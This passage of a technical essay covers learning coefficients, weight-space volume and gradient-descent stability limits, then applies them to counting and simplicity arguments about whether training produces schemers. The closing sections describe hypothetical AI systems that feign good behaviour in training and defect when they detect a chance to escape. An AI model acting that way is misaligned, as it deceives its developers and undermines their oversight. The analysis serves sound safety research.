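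That result concerns a code tied to one architecture, whereas many arguments about simplicity concern short programs. Suppose a machine misreads a certain symbol of a program with probability ε, where ε is an adjustable parameter, and the loss is the squared error of the output probabilities. If the machine reads the symbol once and a misreading spoils the output, the loss grows like ε², and this parameter adds ½ to λ. If it reads the symbol three times and takes the majority reading, the output is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The loss then grows like ε⁴, and the parameter adds only ¼. So of two programs with the same length and the same outputs, the one that corrects errors can have the smaller λ. It is unknown whether neural network training favors such error correction.

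Lau and colleagues construct a starker case, a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the loss grows like (1 − w)², so λ is ½ for the simple function. Near w = 0 it grows like w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16 for the lookup table. A Bayesian learner with this model is biased toward the lookup table.

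The example is part of a reply to Joar Skalse's 2023 criticism of singular learning theory. Skalse objected that explaining the simplicity of trained networks by a preference for low λ is tautological, because a low λ only means that a solution takes up more of the model's parameter space. Lau and colleagues accept this. They call λ a measure of complexity relative to a model, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, and say only that for neural networks it might turn out to be independent of the model in some way. Carlsmith saw the same problem in defining "simple" as "probable beforehand". A low λ can explain why a Bayesian learner picks a solution, but showing that the solution is simple in any other sense requires separate evidence.

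### What the exponent leaves out

Because λ leaves out the constant C, solutions with the same λ can have very different volumes at every practical tolerance. In the two-weight network, every function k · max(x, 0) with positive k has λ = ½, but under a standard Gaussian prior, the volumes for k = 1.37 and k = 1,000 differed by more than 400 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1 in λ changes a Bayesian comparison by a factor of n, the number of examples. With a million examples, that factor is 10⁶, and the constants can easily outweigh it.

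The formula also holds only in the limit as the tolerance c goes to zero. For example, the loss u⁴ + 10⁻⁶u² for a single weight u has λ = ½, because the quadratic term dominates near zero, but it dominates only at losses below about 10⁻¹². At larger tolerances the volume shrinks like c^¼, so an experiment would give an estimate of ¼. A large network can have many almost flat directions, and the measured exponent then depends on the tolerance used.

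The exact learning coefficient is known for few architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an existing formula for a class of simpler singular models can be far from the known values because it applies only at points where the set of perfect solutions is smooth, and derives upper bounds for the remaining points. Watanabe's theorems also rest on technical conditions. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable one of these, relatively finite variance, is for real data.

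### Estimating λ

For large networks, researchers estimate λ by drawing weight settings from around the trained ones. The estimator by Lau and colleagues draws them with a probability density proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖² ), with β = 1/ln n,

and then computes

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at θ*).

This works because, if V(c) grows like c^λ, the amount of weight space with an excess loss near c grows like c^(λ−1). The average excess loss, weighted by e^(−nβc), is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. Researchers usually draw the settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

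The term with γ keeps the sampler near θ*. Without it, the draws could wander off to other solutions. It uses the ordinary Euclidean distance, and this is where coordinates come back in. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, which is less than the ½ that it contributes to λ. With nβ = γ = 100, the two-weight network gets an estimate of about 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.495 at (0.1, 10), while λ is ½ at both. A smaller γ brings both estimates closer to ½, but it also lets the draws move further away, where the quadratic formula no longer describes the loss. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the localized version recovers λ under suitable conditions on γ.

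Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimator is invariant to rescaling. They rescaled two neighboring layers of a small ReLU network against each other by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates of λ agreed up to statistical error. Rescaling stretches the loss surface so much that the plain sampler would need impractically small steps, so they had to use preconditioning, which gives each layer its own step size. They set these step sizes by hand from the known rescaling factor. In a network found by training, the factor is unknown, and the sampler would have to adjust the step sizes as it runs. The test therefore shows that the estimate can be made invariant in an easy case, and Lau and colleagues say that they did not test it in general.

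The best evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true value. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of random networks of this kind, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and the estimates tracked the true values across the whole range. They had to tune the sampler's settings separately for each size. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not have time to spread out and the estimate is too low, and if they are too large, the sampler can become unstable. *From Global to Local* (2025) used deep linear networks as a benchmark and found that samplers with adaptive step sizes did best. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) warns that SGLD estimates are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, and lists the size of this bias as an open problem.

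The true learning coefficient isn't known outside linear networks, so Lau and colleagues only compare estimates made with identical sampler settings. In ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy. In a network with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST, the estimates were around 1,000, about a thousandth of N/2.

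### Language models

Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for a small transformer with 3.4 million weights, trained ten times from different starting points. The estimates were stable across the ten runs and were again a small fraction of the number of weights. Researchers have since applied the estimator to much larger models, with up to 6.9 billion weights in the Pythia series and 9 billion in a reward model, which scores the outputs of other models.

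Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined what such estimates measure. They estimated λ separately for each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. When they increased γ enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate reflected only the prior, so neither setting measured the neighborhood of the trained weights.

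Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the draws to a region in which the predictions barely change. Inside it, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For small steps, the average loss matched the value predicted from the Fisher information to within 0.04%, and at a typical larger setting, terms beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate had thus become a count of Fisher eigenvalues above a threshold that depends on γ and nβ. When they lowered the threshold, the count kept growing, roughly 16-fold for every 100-fold increase in nβ/γ at the high end, because the eigenvalues have no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest. If λ has a definite value for these components, it would appear only at tolerances smaller than those measured.

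The count still carried some information. Ji and colleagues had identified, without using any geometry, which components the model uses to match nested brackets. At the end of training, the components' λ estimates correlated with their importance, measured by switching each one off (a rank correlation of 0.64). On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Across training, a component's count tracked its importance in the model as a whole, but hardly at all for the bracket-matching components. Their importance grew mainly because directions that already mattered came to matter more, which does not change the count. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and it measures steps relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, a choice of fixed coordinates that Ji and colleagues list among its limitations.

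By contrast, the local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for the smaller Pythia 31M shrank like c^(N/2), as it would if no direction in weight space were flat. They note that published estimates of the learning coefficient fall below N/2, its upper limit. They suggest that the difference may come from their use of KL divergence from the trained model instead of the training loss, and from the Gaussian prior, which cuts off flat directions.

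Their method averages r^N, where r is the distance to the region's edge along a random ray, and this may also produce the slope regardless of the true exponent. For a quadratic loss, r is proportional to √c along any ray with a component in a steep direction, which in high dimensions is practically every random ray. So r^N is proportional to c^(N/2) on each sampled ray, however many flat directions there are, as long as the ray reaches the edge before the prior cuts it off. The true exponent must be somewhat lower than N/2, since inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the value and output steps of an attention head leaves the predictions exactly unchanged. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence against a small λ.

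### Networks trained by gradient descent

All the theorems about λ and model choice concern a Bayesian learner. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also steers learning under stochastic gradient descent, but they say this has not been rigorously established. Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

The ResNet-18 experiments also give some reason for doubt. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, yet the estimated λ depended on the learning rate, batch size and momentum. None of these appear in the formula n·L + λ·ln n, so the formula alone cannot predict which solution training will reach. On MNIST, Lau and colleagues also tried entropy-SGD, an optimizer built to minimize the local free energy, and it found solutions with lower estimated λ than ordinary stochastic gradient descent did. Ordinary training therefore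 does not minimize free energy as far as it could, even if it tends toward low free energy.

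## Which of these quantities gradient descent responds to

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. These derivatives depend on the coordinates. When several weight settings compute the same function, they also depend on which of those settings the network has. Raw curvature and other quantities that aren't properties of the function can therefore influence which function training reaches.

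The two-weight network shows this after a single step. Let the training example be x = 1, y = c, so that the network has to learn the slope c, and write g = aw − c for the current error. A step of size η changes the weights to

a − ηgw and w − ηga,

and the slope to

aw − ηg(a² + w²) + η²g²aw.

Suppose the target is c = 2, the step size is 0.1 and the network starts with slope 1. From (1, 1), both weights move to 1.1 and the slope becomes 1.21. From (2, ½), the weights move to 2.05 and 0.7 and the slope becomes 1.435. The two networks started with the same function, data and step size, but now compute different functions. For small steps, the speed at which the slope changes is proportional to a² + w², which is also the squared norm and, at a minimum, the Hessian trace.

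Gradient descent also depends on the units of the parameters. If A = 3a and W = 3w, the derivative with respect to A is a third of the derivative with respect to a, and any change in A changes a by only a third as much. The same step size therefore changes a and w by a ninth as much, and the slope rises only from 1 to about 1.02.

### The stability limit

Close to a minimum, along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss is about ½λu², where u is the distance from the minimum. The derivative is λu, so a gradient step turns u into

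u − ηλu = (1 − ηλ)u.

Near a minimum, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by approximately |1 − ηλ|, so the distance shrinks if this factor is less than 1. If λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Gradient descent can therefore only settle at minima whose largest curvature is at most 2/η.

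In the two-weight network with target slope c, the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + w², which is never less than 2|c|. The flattest weights for this function have |a| = |w|. If even they exceed the limit, so do all others, so gradient descent can hold a slope only if

2|c| ≤ 2/η, or |c| ≤ 1/η.

With a step size of 0.1, it can settle at slopes up to 10.

The step size can also affect which function gradient descent settles at when several fit the data equally well. Take f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, trained on the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1. The coefficients k₁ = k₂ = ½ fit the example, and so do k₁ = 2 and k₂ = −1. At a perfect fit, the only nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is the sum of the four squared weights, which is at least 2(|k₁| + |k₂|), or 2 for the first function and 6 for the second. With a step size of 0.5, the limit on this eigenvalue is 4, so gradient descent can settle at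 the first function but not at the second, whatever weights represent them. The even and lopsided functions from before (½ and ½ against 0.9 and 0.1) both have a smallest curvature of 2, so the step size doesn't distinguish between them.

The preference comes from how the network stores its coefficients. If each coefficient were a single weight, the curvature would be 2 at every solution and no step size would favor one over another. Running gradient descent on ln a and ln w also changes the preference. The largest curvature is then 2c² at every minimum, so the limit becomes |c| ≤ 1/√η, whether or not the weights are balanced.

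### Which functions have a stable minimum

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) turn this into a general definition in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*. They call a function that fits the data stable for step size η if at least one weight setting that computes it is a stable minimum. Like the smallest norm on an orbit, this property does not depend on the particular weights.

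For ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and squared loss, they cite a 2021 theorem by Mulayoff and colleagues, by which every stable function satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The function g depends only on the training inputs. Without g, the left-hand side would be the total change of slope, which also determines the smallest weight norm with which the network can represent a function. Large steps and weight decay therefore push toward similar functions through different mechanisms. The ½ also appears in the two-weight network if we add a trainable constant to its output. The curvature at a perfect fit then rises to a² + w² + 1, and the largest slope at which gradient descent can remain stable falls from 1/η to 1/η − ½.

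The weight g is largest near the middle of the data, falls off toward the edges and is zero outside them, so a stable function can bend sharply near the outermost training points. Nacson and colleagues extend the bound to networks with several inputs and find that on MNIST it predicts well how stability and generalization depend on the step size. They also prove that a stable network with two hidden layers can compute a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well at any fixed step size.

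These theorems assume a perfect fit, which is undesirable when the training labels contain errors. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, drop this assumption for networks with one input. They prove that with noisy labels, gradient descent cannot settle at a perfect fit unless its step size is on the order of 1/n² or smaller for n examples, however many hidden units the network has. The functions it can settle at are again smooth, but the bound on their roughness also depends on the noise and the remaining error. Inside the range of the data, the gap between their training and test error shrinks to zero as n grows.

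Therefore, if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small, the function bends little where the data are, at least for these shallow networks with squared loss. A large eigenvalue does not imply that the function bends sharply, because rescaling the parameters may have caused it.

### Training at the edge of stability

A limit on curvature affects training only if training would otherwise exceed it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it usually would. They tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all training examples in every step. The eigenvalue tended to keep rising while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step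 to step but still fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalization, and for a small transformer trained on text. In one experiment, the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after the eigenvalue had settled. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300, so the larger step size had been limiting the curvature.

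Gradient descent can keep the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian below the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the step size, but training is then slow. When a VGG image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, this eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout training would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

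Wider networks, shallower networks and easier tasks show less progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalue typically drops at the end of training, once the network classifies every example with high confidence. Cohen and colleagues don't know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they don't claim that the eigenvalue is related to generalization.

The derivation of the limit does not explain why training can continue at the edge, since on an exactly quadratic loss the oscillations would grow without bound. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists the explanations researchers have since proposed, including a self-stabilizing effect of the higher-order terms in the loss. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold from a quantity that depends on two consecutive weight settings.

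Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, changes the limit. For full-batch training, Cohen and colleagues derive

(2 + 2β)/η for ordinary momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov's version.

At the common setting β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with ordinary momentum can therefore remain stable at slopes up to 1.9/η, almost twice the limit without momentum. With Nesterov momentum, the limit is only 0.68/η.

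Large networks are almost always trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch for each step, rather than with full batches. Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD the largest eigenvalue doesn't settle at any fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that batch sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, does reach 2/η. When batch sharpness exceeds 2/η, SGD becomes unstable even if the largest eigenvalue of the full loss is still below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for how far below 2/η that eigenvalue stays. The gap grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds a similar regime for SGD with momentum.

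So training does respond to raw curvature, with a threshold that depends on the step size, the batch size and the momentum.

### A stability limit on the quotient space

Miyagawa derives a limit for quotient flatness, the trace of the Hessian after one has removed the symmetries. The argument assumes squared loss and a perfect fit. Near such a minimum, a step on a random batch of B examples multiplies the distance vector by I − ηA, where A is the batch's average curvature matrix. Miyagawa calls the minimum stable if, on average over batches, no vector gets longer. Taking traces then gives

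2 · (average of tr A) ≥ η · (average of tr A²).

The average of tr A is the quotient flatness F, and the average of tr A² is at least F²/B. So 2F ≥ ηF²/B, and

F ≤ 2B/η.

Miyagawa checked this on a small ReLU network with 27 combinations of step size and batch size. The stability condition held for 11 of them, and all 11 satisfied the bound. Substituting 2B/η for F in Miyagawa's earlier bound also limits how steeply the network's output can change near the training examples, and larger steps and smaller batches lower this limit.

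The bound is loose for large batches. With B = 512 and η = 0.1, it allows a trace as large as 10,240. A more serious limitation is that it applies to SGD run on the quotient space, with lengths measured by a metric one chooses there, whereas ordinary SGD takes its steps in weight space.

Whether the bound favors some functions over others depends on the metric. In the two-weight network, the quotient space consists of the slopes k, with loss ½(k − c)². If lengths are ordinary differences in k, the curvature is 1 for every target c, and gradient descent with a step size of 1 is stable at any slope. If lengths are relative changes in k, the curvature is c², and only slopes up to √(2/η) are stable at step size η.

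### What infinitely small steps conserve

The stability limit determines which minima gradient descent can stay at, but where it arrives also depends on the starting weights. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) without weight decay leaves the imbalance a² − w² of the two-weight network unchanged, as follows from the equations for weight decay. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that in deep networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear units, gradient flow keeps the squared norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights constant. Summing over the units in a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighboring weight matrices is also constant. This layer-level result also holds for convolutional networks.

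The reason is the rescaling symmetry. The loss doesn't change along an orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. For one unit, the orbit runs in the direction (w, −a), which gives

w · ∂L/∂w − a · ∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, the left-hand side is −½ times the rate of change of ‖w‖² − ‖a‖², so this difference stays constant. The same argument applies to the linear branch of a gated unit. For weights that feed directly into a normalization layer, it implies that gradient flow conserves the squared norm itself.

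Dong and Cheng describe this geometry for shallow networks. To first order, the part of a weight change along the orbit leaves the function unchanged, and only the remaining part affects it. Gradient flow under the ordinary metric does not move the weights along the orbit, but weight decay does, which balances them.

For the two-weight network, the imbalance D = a² − w² determines where gradient flow ends. At a minimum aw = c, and (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w², so the final curvature is

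√(D² + 4c²).

Networks that start with balanced weights therefore end near the flattest weights that compute the same function. Du and colleagues note that common initialization schemes make the differences between layers small. This is a reason to expect fewer extremely lopsided minima in practice than the rescaling theorems allow.

### How step size and noise break the conservation

Steps of finite size don't conserve the imbalance. Inserting the update into a² − w² gives exactly

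new imbalance = (1 − η²g²) · old imbalance.

Each step thus shrinks the imbalance as long as the error isn't extremely large, and it shrinks it more when the error is larger.

This makes a difference at the edge of stability. Suppose c = 1, the step size is 0.25, and the weights start at a = 3 and w = 0.35. Gradient flow would end at a curvature of about 9.1, above the stability limit of 2/0.25 = 8, so gradient descent overshoots and the slope swings around 1 more and more widely. After 15 steps the swings range from 0.14 to 1.85, and the large errors have reduced the imbalance from 8.9 to 7.3. The swings then die down, and the network settles at about a = 2.56 and w = 0.39, with a curvature of 6.7. The instability has moved the network to a flatter point of the same orbit without any weight decay.

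In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) study the curvature at which gradient flow would end if it started from the current weights, which the formula √(D² + 4c²) gives here. They prove that gradient descent never increases this curvature for products of more than two weights, for a large set of starting points and step sizes. In experiments, it also fell steadily in practical networks, including a ResNet-20, while the loss and the curvature at the current weights oscillated.

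In the example, the curvature ended well below the limit of 8, whereas in the deep networks of Cohen and colleagues it stays right at the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that this gap is common in matrix factorization and two-layer networks. The two-weight network therefore helps explain why the limit exists, but doesn't show how closely large networks approach it.

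Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the training set contains x = 1 twice, with labels c + σ and c − σ, and each step uses one of the two examples at random. The best slope is c, but even there the error on the chosen example has size σ. Each step therefore multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²σ², even though the function has stopped changing on average. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the imbalance halves roughly every 280 steps. If the network can fit every example perfectly, the errors vanish at the minimum, so the imbalance stops shrinking there.

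Du and colleagues show that in matrix factorization, the imbalance stays small if the step size shrinks fast enough over time. In their experiment with a fixed step size, the ratio between the norms of the two factors stayed constant throughout training.

### Adam and natural gradient

Many training methods multiply the gradient by the inverse of some matrix G. Near a minimum, each step then multiplies the displacement from the minimum by I − ηG⁻¹H, so the method can settle there only if the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is at most 2/η. This eigenvalue is the curvature that Kristiadi and colleagues obtain with G as the metric. Invariance alone does not determine which metric to use, but the method's update rule does when the question is which minima it can settle at.

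Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher information as G. In the two-weight network, inverting it in the directions where it isn't zero turns the gradient step into

a − ηgw/(a² + w²) and w − ηga/(a² + w²).

To first order, the slope now changes by −ηg whatever the weights are, so equivalent networks learn at the same speed. The relevant curvature is 1 at every minimum, so a step size below 2 is stable for every slope, and the preference for small slopes disappears. The second-order part of the step still depends on the weights.

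Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The gradients for a and w are gw and ga. If the weights are positive and change slowly, and r is the typical size of recent errors, the divisors are about rw and ra. Ignoring Adam's momentum and the small constant in its denominator, both weights then move by −ηg/r, so Adam conserves a − w instead of a² − w². The relevant curvature at a minimum is (a + w)/r, which is smallest, at 2√c/r, when the weights are equal. The limit is therefore √c ≤ r/η, and r/η falls during training as the errors shrink.

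Adam also lacks a symmetry that plain gradient descent has. If the residual stream of a transformer is rotated before training, plain gradient descent still learns the same functions, because its steps rotate along with the weights. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the rotated network can learn a different function.

### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

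None of these mechanisms involves volume. The volume of a function under a fixed prior doesn't depend on the step size, batch size or optimizer, while the stability limit depends on all three. Volume might still predict most of what training finds if the effects of these mechanisms are small compared with the very large differences in volume between functions.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard and colleagues, 2021) argued that SGD behaves much like drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill a much larger volume than those that generalize badly. Trained networks would then generalize mostly because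 of their architecture, and the specific behavior of gradient descent would matter less.

The direct test is to guess weights at random until a network classifies all training examples correctly, then compare its accuracy on new examples with that of a network trained by gradient descent. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein did this in 2024 and found that the guessed networks generalized worse than those trained by SGD. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. Chiang and colleagues had earlier reported a result more favorable to guessing, which Peleg and Hein attributed to how that study initialized the networks and normalized the loss. But guessing is so slow that Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples and two classes.

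Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with more data. They used a method from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many tasks, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one task, this advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

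Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explains the disagreement, so they tested intermediate dataset sizes using Wang–Landau counts of networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. The table gives the results for the smallest of their three architectures. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training images.

| Data set | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error of random ÷ error of gradient descent |
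|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the behavior of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The accuracy gap between trained and random networks does shrink in most cases, but for the deeper architecture on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. The conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage of gradient descent. On MNIST, the random networks in the table make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage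 grows with more data.

Even with 600 images, training does not find functions in proportion to their volume, since a random network that fits the data would almost never have an accuracy 13 points above the most common one. The comparison is limited because gradient descent cannot adjust weights restricted to +1 or −1. The researchers instead used Adam with BinaryConnect, which trains continuous weights and rounds them to +1 or −1 to compute the output. The networks also have at most about 152,000 weights, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to large networks with continuous weights.

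They also object to volume as an explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a network generalizes well depends on the test data, so "the volume of solutions that generalize well" depends on that data as well as on the network and its training set. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the uneven distribution over functions that random weights produce, and treat the volume hypothesis as one of its consequences. Despite this objection, the claim that random and trained networks reach the same accuracy is testable, and their own experiments test it.

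Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, where the network is a product of weight matrices. It proves that the volume hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width but fails when it is wide compared with its depth, and that gradient descent is necessary for good generalization in the wide case.

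### How data shrink the regions that training finds

Experiments by Fan and colleagues may explain why volume and data interact. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reaches about 98% test accuracy and also fits any 60 of those images. But training on only 60 images finds networks with about 67% test accuracy. As described earlier, the regions around these networks are much larger on that small data set than the region around the network trained on all the images.

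Adding images shrinks all of these regions, but not equally. The regions around networks that fit the old images and misclassify the new ones vanish quickly. Training then finds the largest of the remaining regions, which had been among the smaller ones. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image data, a network trained on a given amount of data always had a larger region than networks trained on more data, when measured on the same loss.

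The shrinkage followed a power law over three orders of magnitude. The largest distance one can move from the minimum before the loss crosses a threshold is proportional to N^α, where N is the number of training examples. The exponent α was −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST, −0.34 for one on CIFAR-10, and −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST. With α = −0.18, a thousand times as much data cuts the distance by a factor of about 3.5, which reduces the volume by roughly 55,000 orders of magnitude in a network with 100,000 weights.

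Other tasks did not follow the pattern. When networks had to separate two intertwined spirals or do modular arithmetic, those trained on larger data sets sometimes had the larger regions. Fan and colleagues explain this by noting that many small regions can have a large total volume, but their method cannot check this explanation because it measures one region at a time.

A second problem appeared when Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply while the volume fell steadily. They see this as consistent with the volume hypothesis because training found the larger region earlier. On that reading, though, volume predicts the order in which training visits solutions rather than where it ends up.

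These comparisons depend on which candidates the researchers happened to train, and none of them measures how often training produces a given function. Scherlis and Belrose call their local-volume results broadly consistent with the hypothesis and suggest a more direct test, which is to estimate the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behavior, rather than the volume of weights that already have that behavior. The volume of starting weights is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behavior, and comparing the two volumes would show how far training departs from random sampling.

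## What a claim that training favors a goal would need from these measures

Carlsmith examines two arguments for expecting training to produce schemers. One is the counting argument. A system that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers rewarded. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the training episode (the stretch of activity for which training gives reward), because behaving well in training helps with almost any such goal. So there are "more" schemers with high reward than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

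Carlsmith calls this the strict version and doesn't rely on it, since training may favor one kind of system regardless of how many there are of each kind. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. In that version, there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

The simplicity argument compares individual goals instead. If training favors simple goals, the huge range of goals that motivate scheming probably includes some that are simpler than any goal of a well-behaved system. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm, because training has to use parameters sparingly. A goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes, which could raise the reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to think that simplicity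 matters at all.

### How much a simple goal saves

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose 2022 analysis Carlsmith discusses, splits a system's complexity into three parts:

complexity = world model + search procedure + goal.

The world model is what the system knows, and the search procedure is how it finds good actions. Hubinger assumes that schemers and non-schemers differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer also has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, and this reasoning may need its own parameters.

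He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it must understand what its developers want in order to play along. The only possible saving is in the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

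Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, and a goal is a pointer to one of the numbers. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, the schemer with the shortest pointer saves about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith warns against relying on this simplified picture, but he thinks the real savings are probably very small too.

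Fifty bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if training found networks in proportion to their volume, and the bits came from an efficient code based on the prior, then each bit saved would double a goal's probability, and 50 bits would make it about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The learning coefficient can produce even larger factors. If the training data determined 50 more weights for one goal than for another, and each added ½ to λ, a Bayesian learner with a million examples would favor the simpler goal by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore reassuring only if training responds to the number of parameters a goal takes up, and not to volume.

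If training strongly favored simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce hydrogen maximizers even when every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions. One could reply that concepts become simpler to use as goals when they matter during training, but then the goal the developers rewarded would become simpler too.

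### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who also co-developed the local-volume estimates, attack both arguments. They first build a parallel argument with a false conclusion, that training should produce a network that overfits. The reasoning is that networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

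One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power 100 million possible functions. Of the functions that get all 992 examples right, only about one in 10 to the power 185 million gets more than half of the other sums right. Trained networks nevertheless generalize on this task.

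Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The result depends on how one divides the outcomes. Assigning equal probability to the six faces of a die gives the right answer, but assigning equal probability to every orientation would wrongly predict that dice can come to rest on their corners.

They object to the simplicity argument partly because, like Carlsmith, they worry that "simple" may just mean "likely". If so, intuitions about which goals are simple don't show which goals are likely. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

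The point about slowly varying functions is weaker for current language models, since Teney and colleagues found less of this preference in random networks that multiply signals, as gated units do. It is also unclear whether a small change in a prompt's wording corresponds to a small change in the numerical inputs that such experiments vary.

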